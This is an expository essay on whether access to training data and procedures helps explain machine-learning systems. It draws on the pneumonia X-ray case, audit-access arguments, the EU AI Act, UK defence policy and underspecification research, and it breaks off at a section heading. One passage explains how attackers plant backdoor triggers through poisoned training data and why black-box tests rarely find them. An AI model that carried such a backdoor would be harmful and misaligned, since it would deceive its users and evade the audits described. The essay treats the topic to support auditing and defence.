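# Operator access to training data and training procedures as a test of whether a machine-learning system can be explained

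## What the question about training data and procedures asks

In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the program does well on a collection of examples, the training data. The resulting behaviour is called learned behaviour because it comes from this process rather than from rules the programmers wrote. Regulators, auditors and armed forces ask whether the people who run such a system can look at its training data and at how its makers trained it. Some of them treat the answer as a test of whether anyone can explain the system.

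Ordinary software rarely raises the question. If a tax program overcharges a household, an auditor can read the code and find the line responsible. The code of a learning system is less help. Hauer, Krafft and Zweig (2023), in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability of artificial intelligence*, divide it into a program that computes a model from data and a program that contains the finished model and applies it to new cases. The first shows how the system learns, but it might look much the same whether the data were X-rays or photographs of dogs. The second holds what the system learned, but as a mass of numbers. Hauer and colleagues argue that neither is sufficient, because the settings that steer training are usually outside the code and the result also depends on the data, the order in which they arrive and the rule for when to stop. They add that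 in most cases nobody needs to read either program, since an outsider can feed the model artificial cases and watch what it decides.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the British nuclear regulator, starts from the conventional case, in which a specification states what the program should do on any input and engineers trace each requirement to a part of the design. For a learned component, the designers can usually write only something like "identify humans within an image", so the training data serves as the specification. This seems a good reason to want to see the data. But Adelard also holds that engineers cannot feasibly trace a flaw in the data through to its effects on the outputs, and that correcting one error by retraining can change behaviour on every other input. Someone who has the training data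 therefore still cannot work out from it how the system will behave.

### From raw text to a released model

The training procedure is everything the developer did to get from the data to the model: the filtering, the training objective, the reward signals, the settings, the order of the stages and the choice of the final version. Most developers keep much of this private. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI published nearly all of it for one family of language models, so *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full view of the stages.

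Developers first collect and filter the data. The Olmo team gathered web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, removed duplicates, and ended with a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They drew a training mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens from this pool, repeating material they rated as higher quality. A list of the pool's contents therefore does not show how often the model was trained on any part of it.

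In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across this mix. Olmo 3 then went through two shorter stages, one on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents.

Fine-tuning then turns a text predictor into a system that answers requests. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes the usual method, in which training continues on example conversations but only the assistant's replies count towards the error that training reduces. The model therefore learns to write replies rather than predict users' messages. Some of Agaram's example conversations were generated, and other developers' models wrote the replies in them. Part of the explanation for Agaram's behaviour may therefore lie in those models' training data, which Agaram's developers never saw.

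The Olmo team next trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a reward signal scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model therefore learns partly from its own output. An inspector would need the tasks and the scoring rule, which a file of documents would not contain.

Training also involves choosing which version of a model to keep, a step that is easy to overlook. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the team ran two midtraining runs side by side, merged the results, and evaluated candidates before choosing one. They tried four learning rates (which control the size of each adjustment) in fine-tuning. After the release, they continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*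 (2026) reports that the Evon team discarded an entire continuation of fine-tuning because of a data-splitting error. The team then started the last pass of the rebuilt version from an earlier saved copy because later copies showed signs of imbalance inside the network. Someone who had only the training examples would not know about these decisions or which of several possible models the developer had released. Even the same procedure on the same data can produce models that score alike but behave differently, which researchers call model multiplicity.

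### Three requests for explanation

"Explain the system" can mean different things. Suppose a hospital runs a program that scores chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. A doctor looking at one patient's X-ray wants to know why it got a high score. The head of radiology wants to know the general rule the program uses to score any image, and where it goes wrong. After a run of missed cases, an investigator wants to know how the program came to follow that rule instead of a better one.

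Several fields draw these distinctions in their own terms. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, a British guide to AI ethics, separates outcome-based explanations, which give the reasoning behind a particular decision, from process-based ones, which show that the team followed good practice in design and use. It classes an account of where the training data came from and how the team checked it as process-based. Showing that a team behaved responsibly can justify its conduct without explaining what caused a bad output. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, a page on the study of machine behaviour, uses the biologist Niko Tinbergen's distinction between the mechanism that produces a behaviour and the development that shaped the mechanism. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats an account of a mechanism as one that identifies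 its parts, their causal interactions and their organisation. Most research on the insides of neural networks has sought such accounts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has generally prioritised describing the mechanisms in trained networks over explaining how and why they form.

Training data and procedures are most directly relevant to the investigator's question. They contain the model's history, and without them an account of how it came to behave as it does is largely guesswork. They can also suggest possible problems for the head of radiology to check. If nearly all the pneumonia images came from one ward, it is worth checking whether the program responds to the ward, but the rule it follows is in the parameters, so confirming it takes experiments on the finished model. Training data and procedures help least with the doctor's question.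 Answering it requires the image and the trained model, and the training set helps only through attribution methods, which try to estimate which examples contributed to a given output.

Full access would not settle even the investigator's question. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) points out that networks develop specialised internal roles that their designers often did not anticipate, although those designers had the data.

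### Who has access, and to what

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is the organisation, including its staff, that runs the system in use. An assessor is a regulator, auditor, certifier or evaluator who judges the system from outside the team that built it, and the public is everyone else. The developer and operator can be the same organisation but often are not. According to Adelard, most commercial users start from a model that someone else trained and fine-tune it on their own data. That model often lacks provenance, a record of where its data came from and what its makers did to it. An operator in that position has only its own fine-tuning data and none of the data used in earlier training.

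The meaning of "operator" varies between texts. In the European Union's AI Act, it covers providers (who develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name), product manufacturers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and deployers (who use the system). Military and industrial texts usually mean the person or unit at the controls, and Adelard means the staff of a nuclear plant. A rule that operators must be able to inspect the training data requires almost nothing new if the operator is the provider that trained the model, but a great deal if it is a hospital or regiment that bought one. People who debate operator access generally have the buyer in mind.

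These parties also differ in what they can examine. Black-box access only allows a party to send inputs to a trained model and see its outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, settings, documents and internal test results. A party may have one kind of access without the others. For example, anyone can download the parameters of an "open-weight" model and still know very little about its training data.

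Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documents of 41 language-model releases against 24 disclosure criteria about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 criteria on average, and the other 14, whose developers had also opened their code and data resources, met 16.1. Islam and Zaman note that this gap is partly built in, because openness of code and data both defined the groups and earned points. Among the open-weight releases, 23 disclosed the size of the training data, five how the developer acquired it, and none its make-up by subject area. A chatbot did the initial coding of the documents, and both authors then checked every entry.

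Their audit also helps separate three things that "access to the data" can mean. Raw data is the examples themselves, as in the Olmo 3 release or the similarly complete one that *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes. Records are papers and logs that show where the examples came from, how the developer filtered them and in what proportions it used them. A summary gives only an outline. Meta's report on its first Llama model named its sources and the share of each. Later Llama reports gave broader categories, even when they included more detail about processing. Naming Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, does not show which pages a developer kept or what it did to them.

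Hauer and colleagues also distinguish disclosure, in which a developer hands over fixed information, from inspection, in which an outsider can query the data or the model. The holder of the material can allow inspection without handing over a copy by granting mediated access, which lets the outsider examine the material under conditions that keep it under the holder's control.

### Chest X-rays from three hospitals

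A medical study shows what examining the training set can add. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

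A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Networks trained on images from only one of the two hospitals did worse on images from the other. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana images, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop. Overall, performance was significantly lower on images from hospitals not used in training in three of five comparisons.

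The network scored 0.931 on the mixed images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. This would make sense if some of its success on the mixture came from telling the hospitals apart. Knowing the hospital would help because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images.

Rough arithmetic shows that a scorer could do well from those two percentages alone, without using the lungs. The joint test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the overall rates, about 92% of the pneumonia images in it came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH. Suppose a scorer gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one, and is tested on random pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. In about 73% of pairs, the pneumonia image is from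 Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so the scorer ranks them correctly. In about 25%, both come from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half. The total is roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this check after outside reviewers had seen their analysis, and got 0.861.

The team trained another network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. A metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture helped, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves.

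That shows the information was available, but the pneumonia detector may not have used it. To find out, the team built new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score at those hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The network design and training method were the same, so the mix of the data caused the difference.

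No single output would have revealed this problem. A high score for a Mount Sinai patient who had pneumonia was correct, and a doctor checking it would have found nothing wrong. The level of access also matters, because a summary such as "chest X-rays from two American hospitals" would have hidden the problem, while a record of pneumonia rates by hospital reveals it. Other clues were only in the raw images. Within Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive held the emergency images with their colours inverted. A network separated the two departments' images perfectly, and pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the images by hand.

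The study has limits. The team could not rule out other differences between the hospitals, and the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images was more likely to mark a case as positive, which may have widened the gap in rates. The networks were also very small by present standards, with about seven million parameters. Each image came from a known hospital, but nobody can sort trillions of tokens of web text by source so neatly.

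Testing at a new site would have revealed the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 without access to the training images, and such testing has since become ordinary practice in some of this research. *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection* (2026) warns that a test set split off from the training data shares its origin and bias, and adds a separate set of X-rays for that reason. But Zech and colleagues could not have explained the fall with a test in Indiana alone. They also needed the pneumonia rates at the other two hospitals and the freedom to retrain the model.

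## The case for requiring access

Supporters of compulsory access want outsiders to be able to do for any important system what Zech and colleagues did for their pneumonia detectors. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in detail for giving auditors such access. They say outside-the-box access helps auditors design and run better tests, gives them clues about where problems may lie, and lets them trace a problem to its source.

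### Tests, clues and causes

A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers must choose which to use. Casper and colleagues argue that testers with only black-box access rely on rules of thumb about which inputs matter, and that their results depend on those choices. Knowing how the developer built the model narrows the choice. An auditor who knew how much pneumonia rates differed between the two hospitals in the X-ray study would score the detector on each hospital separately as well as on both together, and would see the weakness that was not visible in the combined score.

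Access also helps auditors check repairs. Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot no longer recommends unsafe drug doses, and a tester asks about ten common drugs and gets safe answers. If the tester can see that the corrective fine-tuning examples cover only those ten drugs, they know to ask about others. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can judge a repair better if they have the fine-tuning data and the versions of the model from before and after it. The developer's internal test results also help, because they let auditors focus on what the developer didn't test. Auditors benefit from the developer's code and settings too. To test whether a little extra training would bring back a harmful ability, they need settings that may have taken the developer weeks or months to find.

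Access also makes it easier to judge whether a good test score is reliable. If the questions in a public test were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and searching the data is the most direct way to check whether they were there.

Testers would probably never think to look for some problems. Casper and colleagues cite audits by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training sets. Earlier users of those sets had overlooked it, and someone sending prompts to a finished model would have had to guess that it was there. Casper and colleagues also give the example of a developer who uses people's judgements as training data. If those people were unrepresentative of the population, the model may have picked up their biases, and an auditor who knows who they were knows which biases to look for.

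Deliberate tampering is even harder to find by testing. An attacker who gets examples into the training data can create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a certain trigger. This is a particular worry when the data come from the public internet. A tester who does not know the trigger can find it only by luck, and Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors. An inspector with access to the data has a chance of noticing the planted examples.

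Tracing a problem to its source helps in fixing it and in deciding who is to blame. The data and training records may show that a fault resulted from a choice the developer made knowingly, or that the developer released the model even though its own tests had revealed the fault. Casper and colleagues expect developers to take fewer risks if they know an auditor will see this evidence.

To trace a failure back to the data, an investigator looks through the data for things that might have caused it. This is easier than the task Adelard considers infeasible, in which an engineer starts from a known flaw in the data and tries to predict its effects, but it only identifies possible causes. Confirming them can take retraining, as it did for Zech and colleagues. Retraining a small network takes little compute, but almost no outside auditor has the resources to retrain the largest language models.

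Casper and colleagues support their case with examples from other people's research. They did not compare audits of the same system with and without access to its training data, so their paper gives good reason to think that access can help but does not measure how often or how much.

### Why operators might need it too

An argument about auditors does not automatically apply to the hospital or regiment that runs a system, but Adelard's report for the British nuclear regulator contains some reasons that apply specifically to operators.

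One argument for requiring access is that operators are the first to see conditions change. Adelard expects a learned system to behave unpredictably on inputs that its training data represented poorly, and warns that its behaviour may change as the conditions of use move away from that data. Staff who know that a camera system learned from images taken in clear weather have a reason to distrust it in fog. Testing beforehand is unlikely to cover every such case. A learned model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs, so correct answers on two inputs do not guarantee a correct answer on one that lies between them.

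Another reason to require access is that operators have to supervise the system. Adelard points out that a human supervisor adds safety only if they can tell when to step in and can do so in time. It concludes that operators will need to scrutinise and challenge outputs, and that the interface will have to let them query the system's reasoning, the "used dataset" and the way it presents results. (The quoted phrase could cover data that the system consults while running as well as its training data.) Adelard concedes that this will be difficult where the data are vast.

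Supporters of access can also reasonably argue that, in fairness, people who must answer for a system should be able to find out what it learned from. Adelard warns that organisations often put a person "in the loop" as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors that nobody could easily have explained or spotted.

Established policy in the British civil nuclear sector also supports requiring access. Under that policy, the case for a computer-based safety system has two parts: a demonstration of excellence at every stage of production, and an independent assessment of whether the finished system is fit for its purpose. An operator that knows nothing about a model's training can hardly demonstrate excellence in its production. In non-binding advice to the regulator, Adelard says developers should keep the data and the model under version control so that they can reproduce the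 final system, and should justify the relevance of the training data. But it also doubts how much a well-run process can prove about most learned models, because good practice does not prevent or remove faults in them as it does in ordinary software.

Not all of these reasons require access to the raw data. The staff who distrust the camera in fog need to know what weather the images covered, which a good description of the data could include. An operator needs the raw data when it has reason to doubt the description, or when nobody thought to describe something that turned out to matter, such as the inverted colours in the Mount Sinai emergency images.

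### Understanding as an official requirement

Official texts have been quicker to require that systems be understood than that they be inspected. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission, published an assessment list in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One question under explainability is whether an organisation has assessed if it can analyse its training and testing data, and if it can change and update them over time. One suggested measure for traceability is to document how the developer trained a learning system, including which input data the team gathered and selected, and how.

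The list was voluntary, and its wording is weaker than it first appears, because an organisation that checks whether it can analyse the data has answered the question even if it finds that it cannot. The group meant the list for deployers as well as developers, but "your" training data fits poorly for a deployer that bought its system and never had the data. Still, the question makes the ability to examine the data part of being able to explain the system, which is the view at issue here.

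In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, proposed five principles for military AI. The "Traceable" principle in the board's *AI Principles* calls for the department's engineering discipline to be advanced enough that "technical experts" have an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes and operational methods of its AI systems. The principle also covers auditable methods, data sources and design documents.

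The US Department of Defense adopted the principles on 21 February 2020. In the version reported in the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, "relevant personnel" replaced "technical experts". The new phrase can include a commander who decides whether to use a system, or a soldier at the controls. This is better for operators than the old wording, which a department could satisfy with a few engineers in a laboratory. But the new wording is vaguer. The principle does not define who is relevant, and an "appropriate" understanding for a soldier may be much less than for an engineer. Under either version, a department could still keep the details among specialists.

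The principle's subject also changed, from the general state of the department's engineering in the board's proposal to how the department develops and deploys its AI capabilities in the adopted version. This change deserves more attention than it got, because it makes it easier to ask whether the people responsible for a particular system understand how it came about.

The US Department of Defense's *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021), a memorandum from the Deputy Secretary, reaffirmed the principles and applied them to all of the department's AI capabilities "of any scale". It directed senior leaders to implement the principles as the department develops, procures and deploys AI, so the principles were internal policy that also covered purchased systems. But neither the principle nor the memorandum gives anyone a right to demand a supplier's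 data, and the texts don't specify who may audit the "auditable" data sources. The department now keeps its 2020 announcement in a historical collection, which it warns may contain outdated information, so the announcement alone is poor evidence of current policy.

### Who may see what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it does provide for inspection of the data. It gives different rights to different parties, and the operator gets the least. (The Act leaves out systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.)

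A hospital that buys a high-risk X-ray system is a deployer under the Act. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the law as amended up to 27 July 2026, sets out the provider's obligations to the hospital. The system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions for use. These must cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe features that help explain the system's output.

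The article mentions training data once. It requires the instructions to give, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data, or any other relevant information about the training, validation and testing data sets, taking into account the system's purpose. (Developers use validation data to check a model during training.) The provider can argue that the information is not appropriate or not relevant, and the "or" might let it describe only what images the system accepts. A sentence naming the hospitals that supplied the training images might be enough. The article gives the hospital using the system no right to look at those images or count the cases. But the list of required information is a minimum, so a buyer with enough bargaining power can negotiate for more.

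A market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale, has much stronger rights of access. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Article 74*, providers must give it "full access" to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data sets behind a high-risk system. The access must be relevant and limited to what the authority needs for its tasks. It can be remote, through a programming interface or similar tools, with security safeguards. The authority must keep what it obtains confidential. It is not always a specialist in AI. It is normally the financial supervisor for a bank's lending system, and a data protection authority for many police systems.

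Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request, need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. Examining the data and documents first suits a learned system, whose code explains little, but it could hinder study of the training procedure. If "source code" includes the programs that filtered the data or computed the reward signal, the authority can see the data at once but may have to wait to see exactly how the developer used it.

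Certifiers have a similar right to the data. When a system goes through outside certification, it is assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. Point 4.3 of the European Commission's *Annex VII* gives this body full access to the training, validation and testing data sets, again where relevant and limited to what it needs. Point 4.4, which Blue Note Logic reproduces on its compliance site, lets it require further evidence or tests from the provider. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the association of Europe's medical-device certifiers, expects its members to need access to manufacturers' data sets, within the limits of data protection law, and sometimes independent data sets for extra tests.

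So the authority and the certifier may examine the X-rays, while the hospital that uses the system every day is entitled only to information about them. One reason is that a provider may have hundreds of customers, and every copy or login adds to the risk to patients' privacy and trade secrets. Another is that an authority has legal duties of confidentiality and can compare several products. But the hospital will often be the first to notice a problem, and it has the local records that an investigator would want to compare with the training set.

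None of this has had much practical effect yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Another firm's summary, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, places the postponed requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections include Article 13 but not Article 74, which is in the ninth chapter, so the authorities' right to the data does not appear to be postponed. But they will probably have little occasion to use it until the rules that classify systems as high-risk, in Section 1, and the requirements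 for those systems, in Section 2, apply.

### Buying a system for British defence

The UK Ministry of Defence has had to deal with the buyer's problem because outside companies supply much of its AI. Its directive to staff, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff ought to follow as far as possible.

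Staff must have the same confidence in an AI system from outside the ministry as in one the ministry developed. They must make sure that the provenance of all training and test data, including third-party data, has been assured and documented. The ministry wants to know that the data are fit for purpose, that its use of them is legal and ethical, and that no adversary has planted weaknesses in them. Before anyone reuses or retrains an existing model, the risk owner must also be satisfied that they have appropriate access to relevant information about it, such as its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses, and the conditions it was designed for.

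The directive's wording on access to data is weaker than its compulsory rules on provenance. Contracts "should consider" support over the system's life, including access to data and algorithms as well as the finished models. The stated purpose is support, which suggests maintenance and updating more than explanation, although the directive adds that contracts should also address people's need to understand the system. A project team could therefore follow every compulsory provenance rule and still have no right to examine the training data.

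Other parts of the directive are hard to carry out unless someone examines the training data. If a system learns a required behaviour, staff must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intention behind that requirement. The data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For instance, the training images should come from sensors with the same characteristics as those on the system in the field, and rare objects may need to appear more often than in reality so that the model learns to recognise them. To check a supplier's claims about any of this, staff have to look at the data or send someone who can.

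The provenance rule may be too strict for some of the systems it covers, which include large language models used in human resources. A supplier might build such a tool on an open-weight model, and most of the open-weight releases in Islam and Zaman's audit did not disclose how the developer had acquired its pretraining data. The supplier might learn more from the developer privately, but often it still could not meet the directive's requirement to document the provenance of all the data. The directive allows for this to some extent. Its cover note describes it as an ideal end state in many ways, and staff who cannot comply with a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the added risk.

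The ministry's directive, too, is best read as giving only qualified support for seeing the data, though it strongly supports knowing where they came from. It acknowledges that designers and operators may understand in depth how a system was trained and still be unable to explain an individual decision, and concludes that effectiveness and performance are what matter. It also requires staff to take account of security, privacy and intellectual property, and recommends finding other ways to understand a system sufficiently when there are good reasons to withhold something.

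### Access without comprehension

An obvious objection is that most operators would not know what to do with the data. A radiographer is not a statistician, and a soldier under fire has no time to consult a training set. The amount of data alone can make access look pointless. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 30,000 years to read the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main training mix.

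The point about time is the easier one to answer, because few people would expect anyone to study training data in the middle of an operation. Studying it is useful before the organisation puts the system into service, when it wants to use the system somewhere new, and after something has gone wrong. At those times, the operator is an organisation with engineers, safety staff and perhaps consultants, and they do not need to read everything. A computer can calculate pneumonia rates by hospital in seconds, and a search can show whether a data set contains any images from a certain scanner. Some discoveries depend on a person looking at examples, as with the inverted colours, but a sample may be enough.

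Lack of skill is a more serious obstacle. When the Ministry of Defence issued its directive, it had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. Staff must be trained and supervised until they are competent, and where the ministry lacks the expertise, it must bring in outside organisations to supervise and train them. A small clinic, unlike a ministry, probably cannot afford that. Casper and colleagues suggest that technical help from the developer can be a useful form of outside-the-box access. This would help the clinic but make it depend on the company whose work it wants to check.

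The directive also recognises that people need different kinds of understanding, and that "not everyone will need to know every aspect" of a system's design. Staff must identify each group that deals with the system and work out how much it needs to know. A soldier might therefore learn the conditions in which the system becomes unreliable, while an engineer in the same force examines the data that explain why.

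A stronger version of the objection also applies to experts, because the data alone do not show how the model will behave. An operator who has the data but cannot run experiments may suspect problems without being able to confirm or rule them out. An operator who finds nothing alarming in the data and becomes less cautious could be worse off than before.

This weakens the case for giving raw data to every buyer. It weakens the case much less for assessors, who can develop the skills once and use them on many systems, and for operators who retrain a model or move it to conditions its developer never planned for. For an ordinary buyer such as the hospital, it may be sensible to let an authority examine the data, as the AI Act does, as long as the hospital can get an answer when it has a specific suspicion. But if the hospital began to suspect that its X-ray system was responding to the ward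 instead of the lungs, neither Article 13 nor Article 74 would entitle it to have someone check the training images, or to learn the result if the authority did.

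## The case for judging the trained model instead

The hospital has no right to see the training images, but it can run X-rays of its own patients through the program and check whether healthy patients on one ward score higher than healthy patients on another. If they do, the hospital has good evidence of a fault. This kind of test examines the program that will score the patients, whereas the training set is only one of the things that went into it.

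In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors need evidence about the trained model before any other kind. They consider four things a developer could give an auditor access to: the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model.

### From the data to the finished model

Cen and Alur accept that training data can suggest where to look for problems. If a group of people has few examples in the data, the system may serve them badly. But the same data can produce many models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so they expect little from strict rules about what a training set must contain. A developer could fill half of a face-recognition data set with women and still produce a model that recognises men better. Cen and Alur see more value in inspections that encourage developers to keep their data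 in good order.

The training procedure shows what the developer was aiming for and how it chose the final version, so an auditor may spot a badly chosen objective. But one procedure can lead to many models, so it gives only indirect evidence about the finished product. Cen and Alur add that the procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial product. It is therefore what the company least wants to hand over to an auditor.

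The untrained model, which Cen and Alur call the "skeleton", is the design of the network and its connections to other components, without the parameter values. When Twitter, now X, published the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that about half of the posts a user saw came from accounts that user followed and half from other accounts. They still could not work out from the skeleton exactly how the system would behave.

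The trained model is the only part people will use. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the parameters to also inspecting every component. Intermediate levels of access include seeing the probabilities behind an answer or being allowed to fine-tune the model. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least black-box access. If a query produces a bad output, the auditor knows that this system produces it, whereas a flaw in the training data may have had no effect.

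Black-box access also has practical advantages. It exposes few trade secrets and little personal data, and auditors can use it before release to test situations that have not yet come up. The same test works on competing products, and on the next version of each, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. Auditors can also query a program thousands of times. Cen and Alur point out that auditing a company's human recruiters this way would be slow, and that the recruiters could pretend to be fairer than they are.

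Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum and say some audits need more. But they think auditors often do not need access to the whole training pipeline, partly because nobody could tailor a large auditing scheme to the details of every system.

### Many models from the same training

This argument depends on how far the data and procedure determine the trained model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developer set aside for testing. Underspecification is one source of model multiplicity.

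One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. The model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from the early figures. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.4 and D is 5, but also if β is 0.3 and D is 10. Both versions fit the early figures equally well, but infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first and about 30% in the second. A program that fits the model to early figures may settle on either, depending on its initial guess. In their simulation, D'Amour and colleagues got predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

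A neural network has millions or billions of parameters. Training starts them at random values and usually takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed controls these random choices. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition networks on the same photographs with the same procedure, changing only the seed. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

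Networks with similar accuracy can also give very different answers. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the 50 networks averaged 25.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Yet any two of them disagreed on about half of these photographs, compared with 16% of those in the ordinary test.

The team found the same pattern in systems designed for real use. They made ten versions of a program that looks for diabetic eye disease, differing only in some of the random values at the start of fine-tuning. The versions' scores varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Ten versions of a program for skin conditions also seemed to vary in how well they handled one of the darker skin types, though the team described that result as exploratory.

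Their language experiment is the most relevant to anyone who wants to inspect data. The team pretrained the language model BERT five times on the same text and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models did this about equally well, and their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The team then measured how strongly each model associated occupations with women or men, and compared this with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. An inspector who found gender stereotypes in the text would have been right to worry, but could not have told how heavily a particular model relied on them.

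A developer could record the seed, but that alone does not solve the problem. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained small image-recognition networks whose starting values differed in only one parameter, by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The finished networks varied about as much as networks with entirely different starting values. Tiny irregularities in the software that does the arithmetic had a similar effect, even with the same seed. Developers can switch these off, but doing so reduced speed by about 15% in the case Summers and Dinneen tested.

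If the irregularities in training were switched off and every setting were recorded, an inspector could in principle reproduce a model exactly. But to find out from that record what the model does, they would still have to run the training again and test the result.

The training data can still explain some faults. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by a mismatch between the training data and the task. All models trained in the same way should share the second kind of failure. The pneumonia detector in the X-ray study is probably an example, since any network, whatever its seed, could raise its score by recognising the hospital. An inspector can anticipate that kind of fault from the data, but can't tell how a particular model turned out where the data allowed several possibilities.

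There is less evidence about how much this randomness matters for large language models, and it is mixed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 small models. It found that how often a model refused harmful requests depended strongly on the data, but which ones it refused depended more on the particular training run than on the data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, and found that they were about equally accurate on familiar material but diverged on unfamiliar material. Randomness can therefore also enter through the reward signal.

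Other results suggest more stability. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that training followed a very similar course in all but a few of 50 language-model runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained from different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones did not. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a three-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks. But models with similar averages can still behave differently, as the 50 image networks showed. All these models are small by commercial standards, and few organisations could afford to train a leading model even ten times to find out how much the copies differ.

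A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. D'Amour and colleagues make this point about stress tests of their language models, which check behaviour under specially chosen conditions. Each result describes one saved model, not the method that produced it. If a supplier retrains its X-ray system, even on the same data, the hospital needs to test it again.

### An audit as a test of a claim

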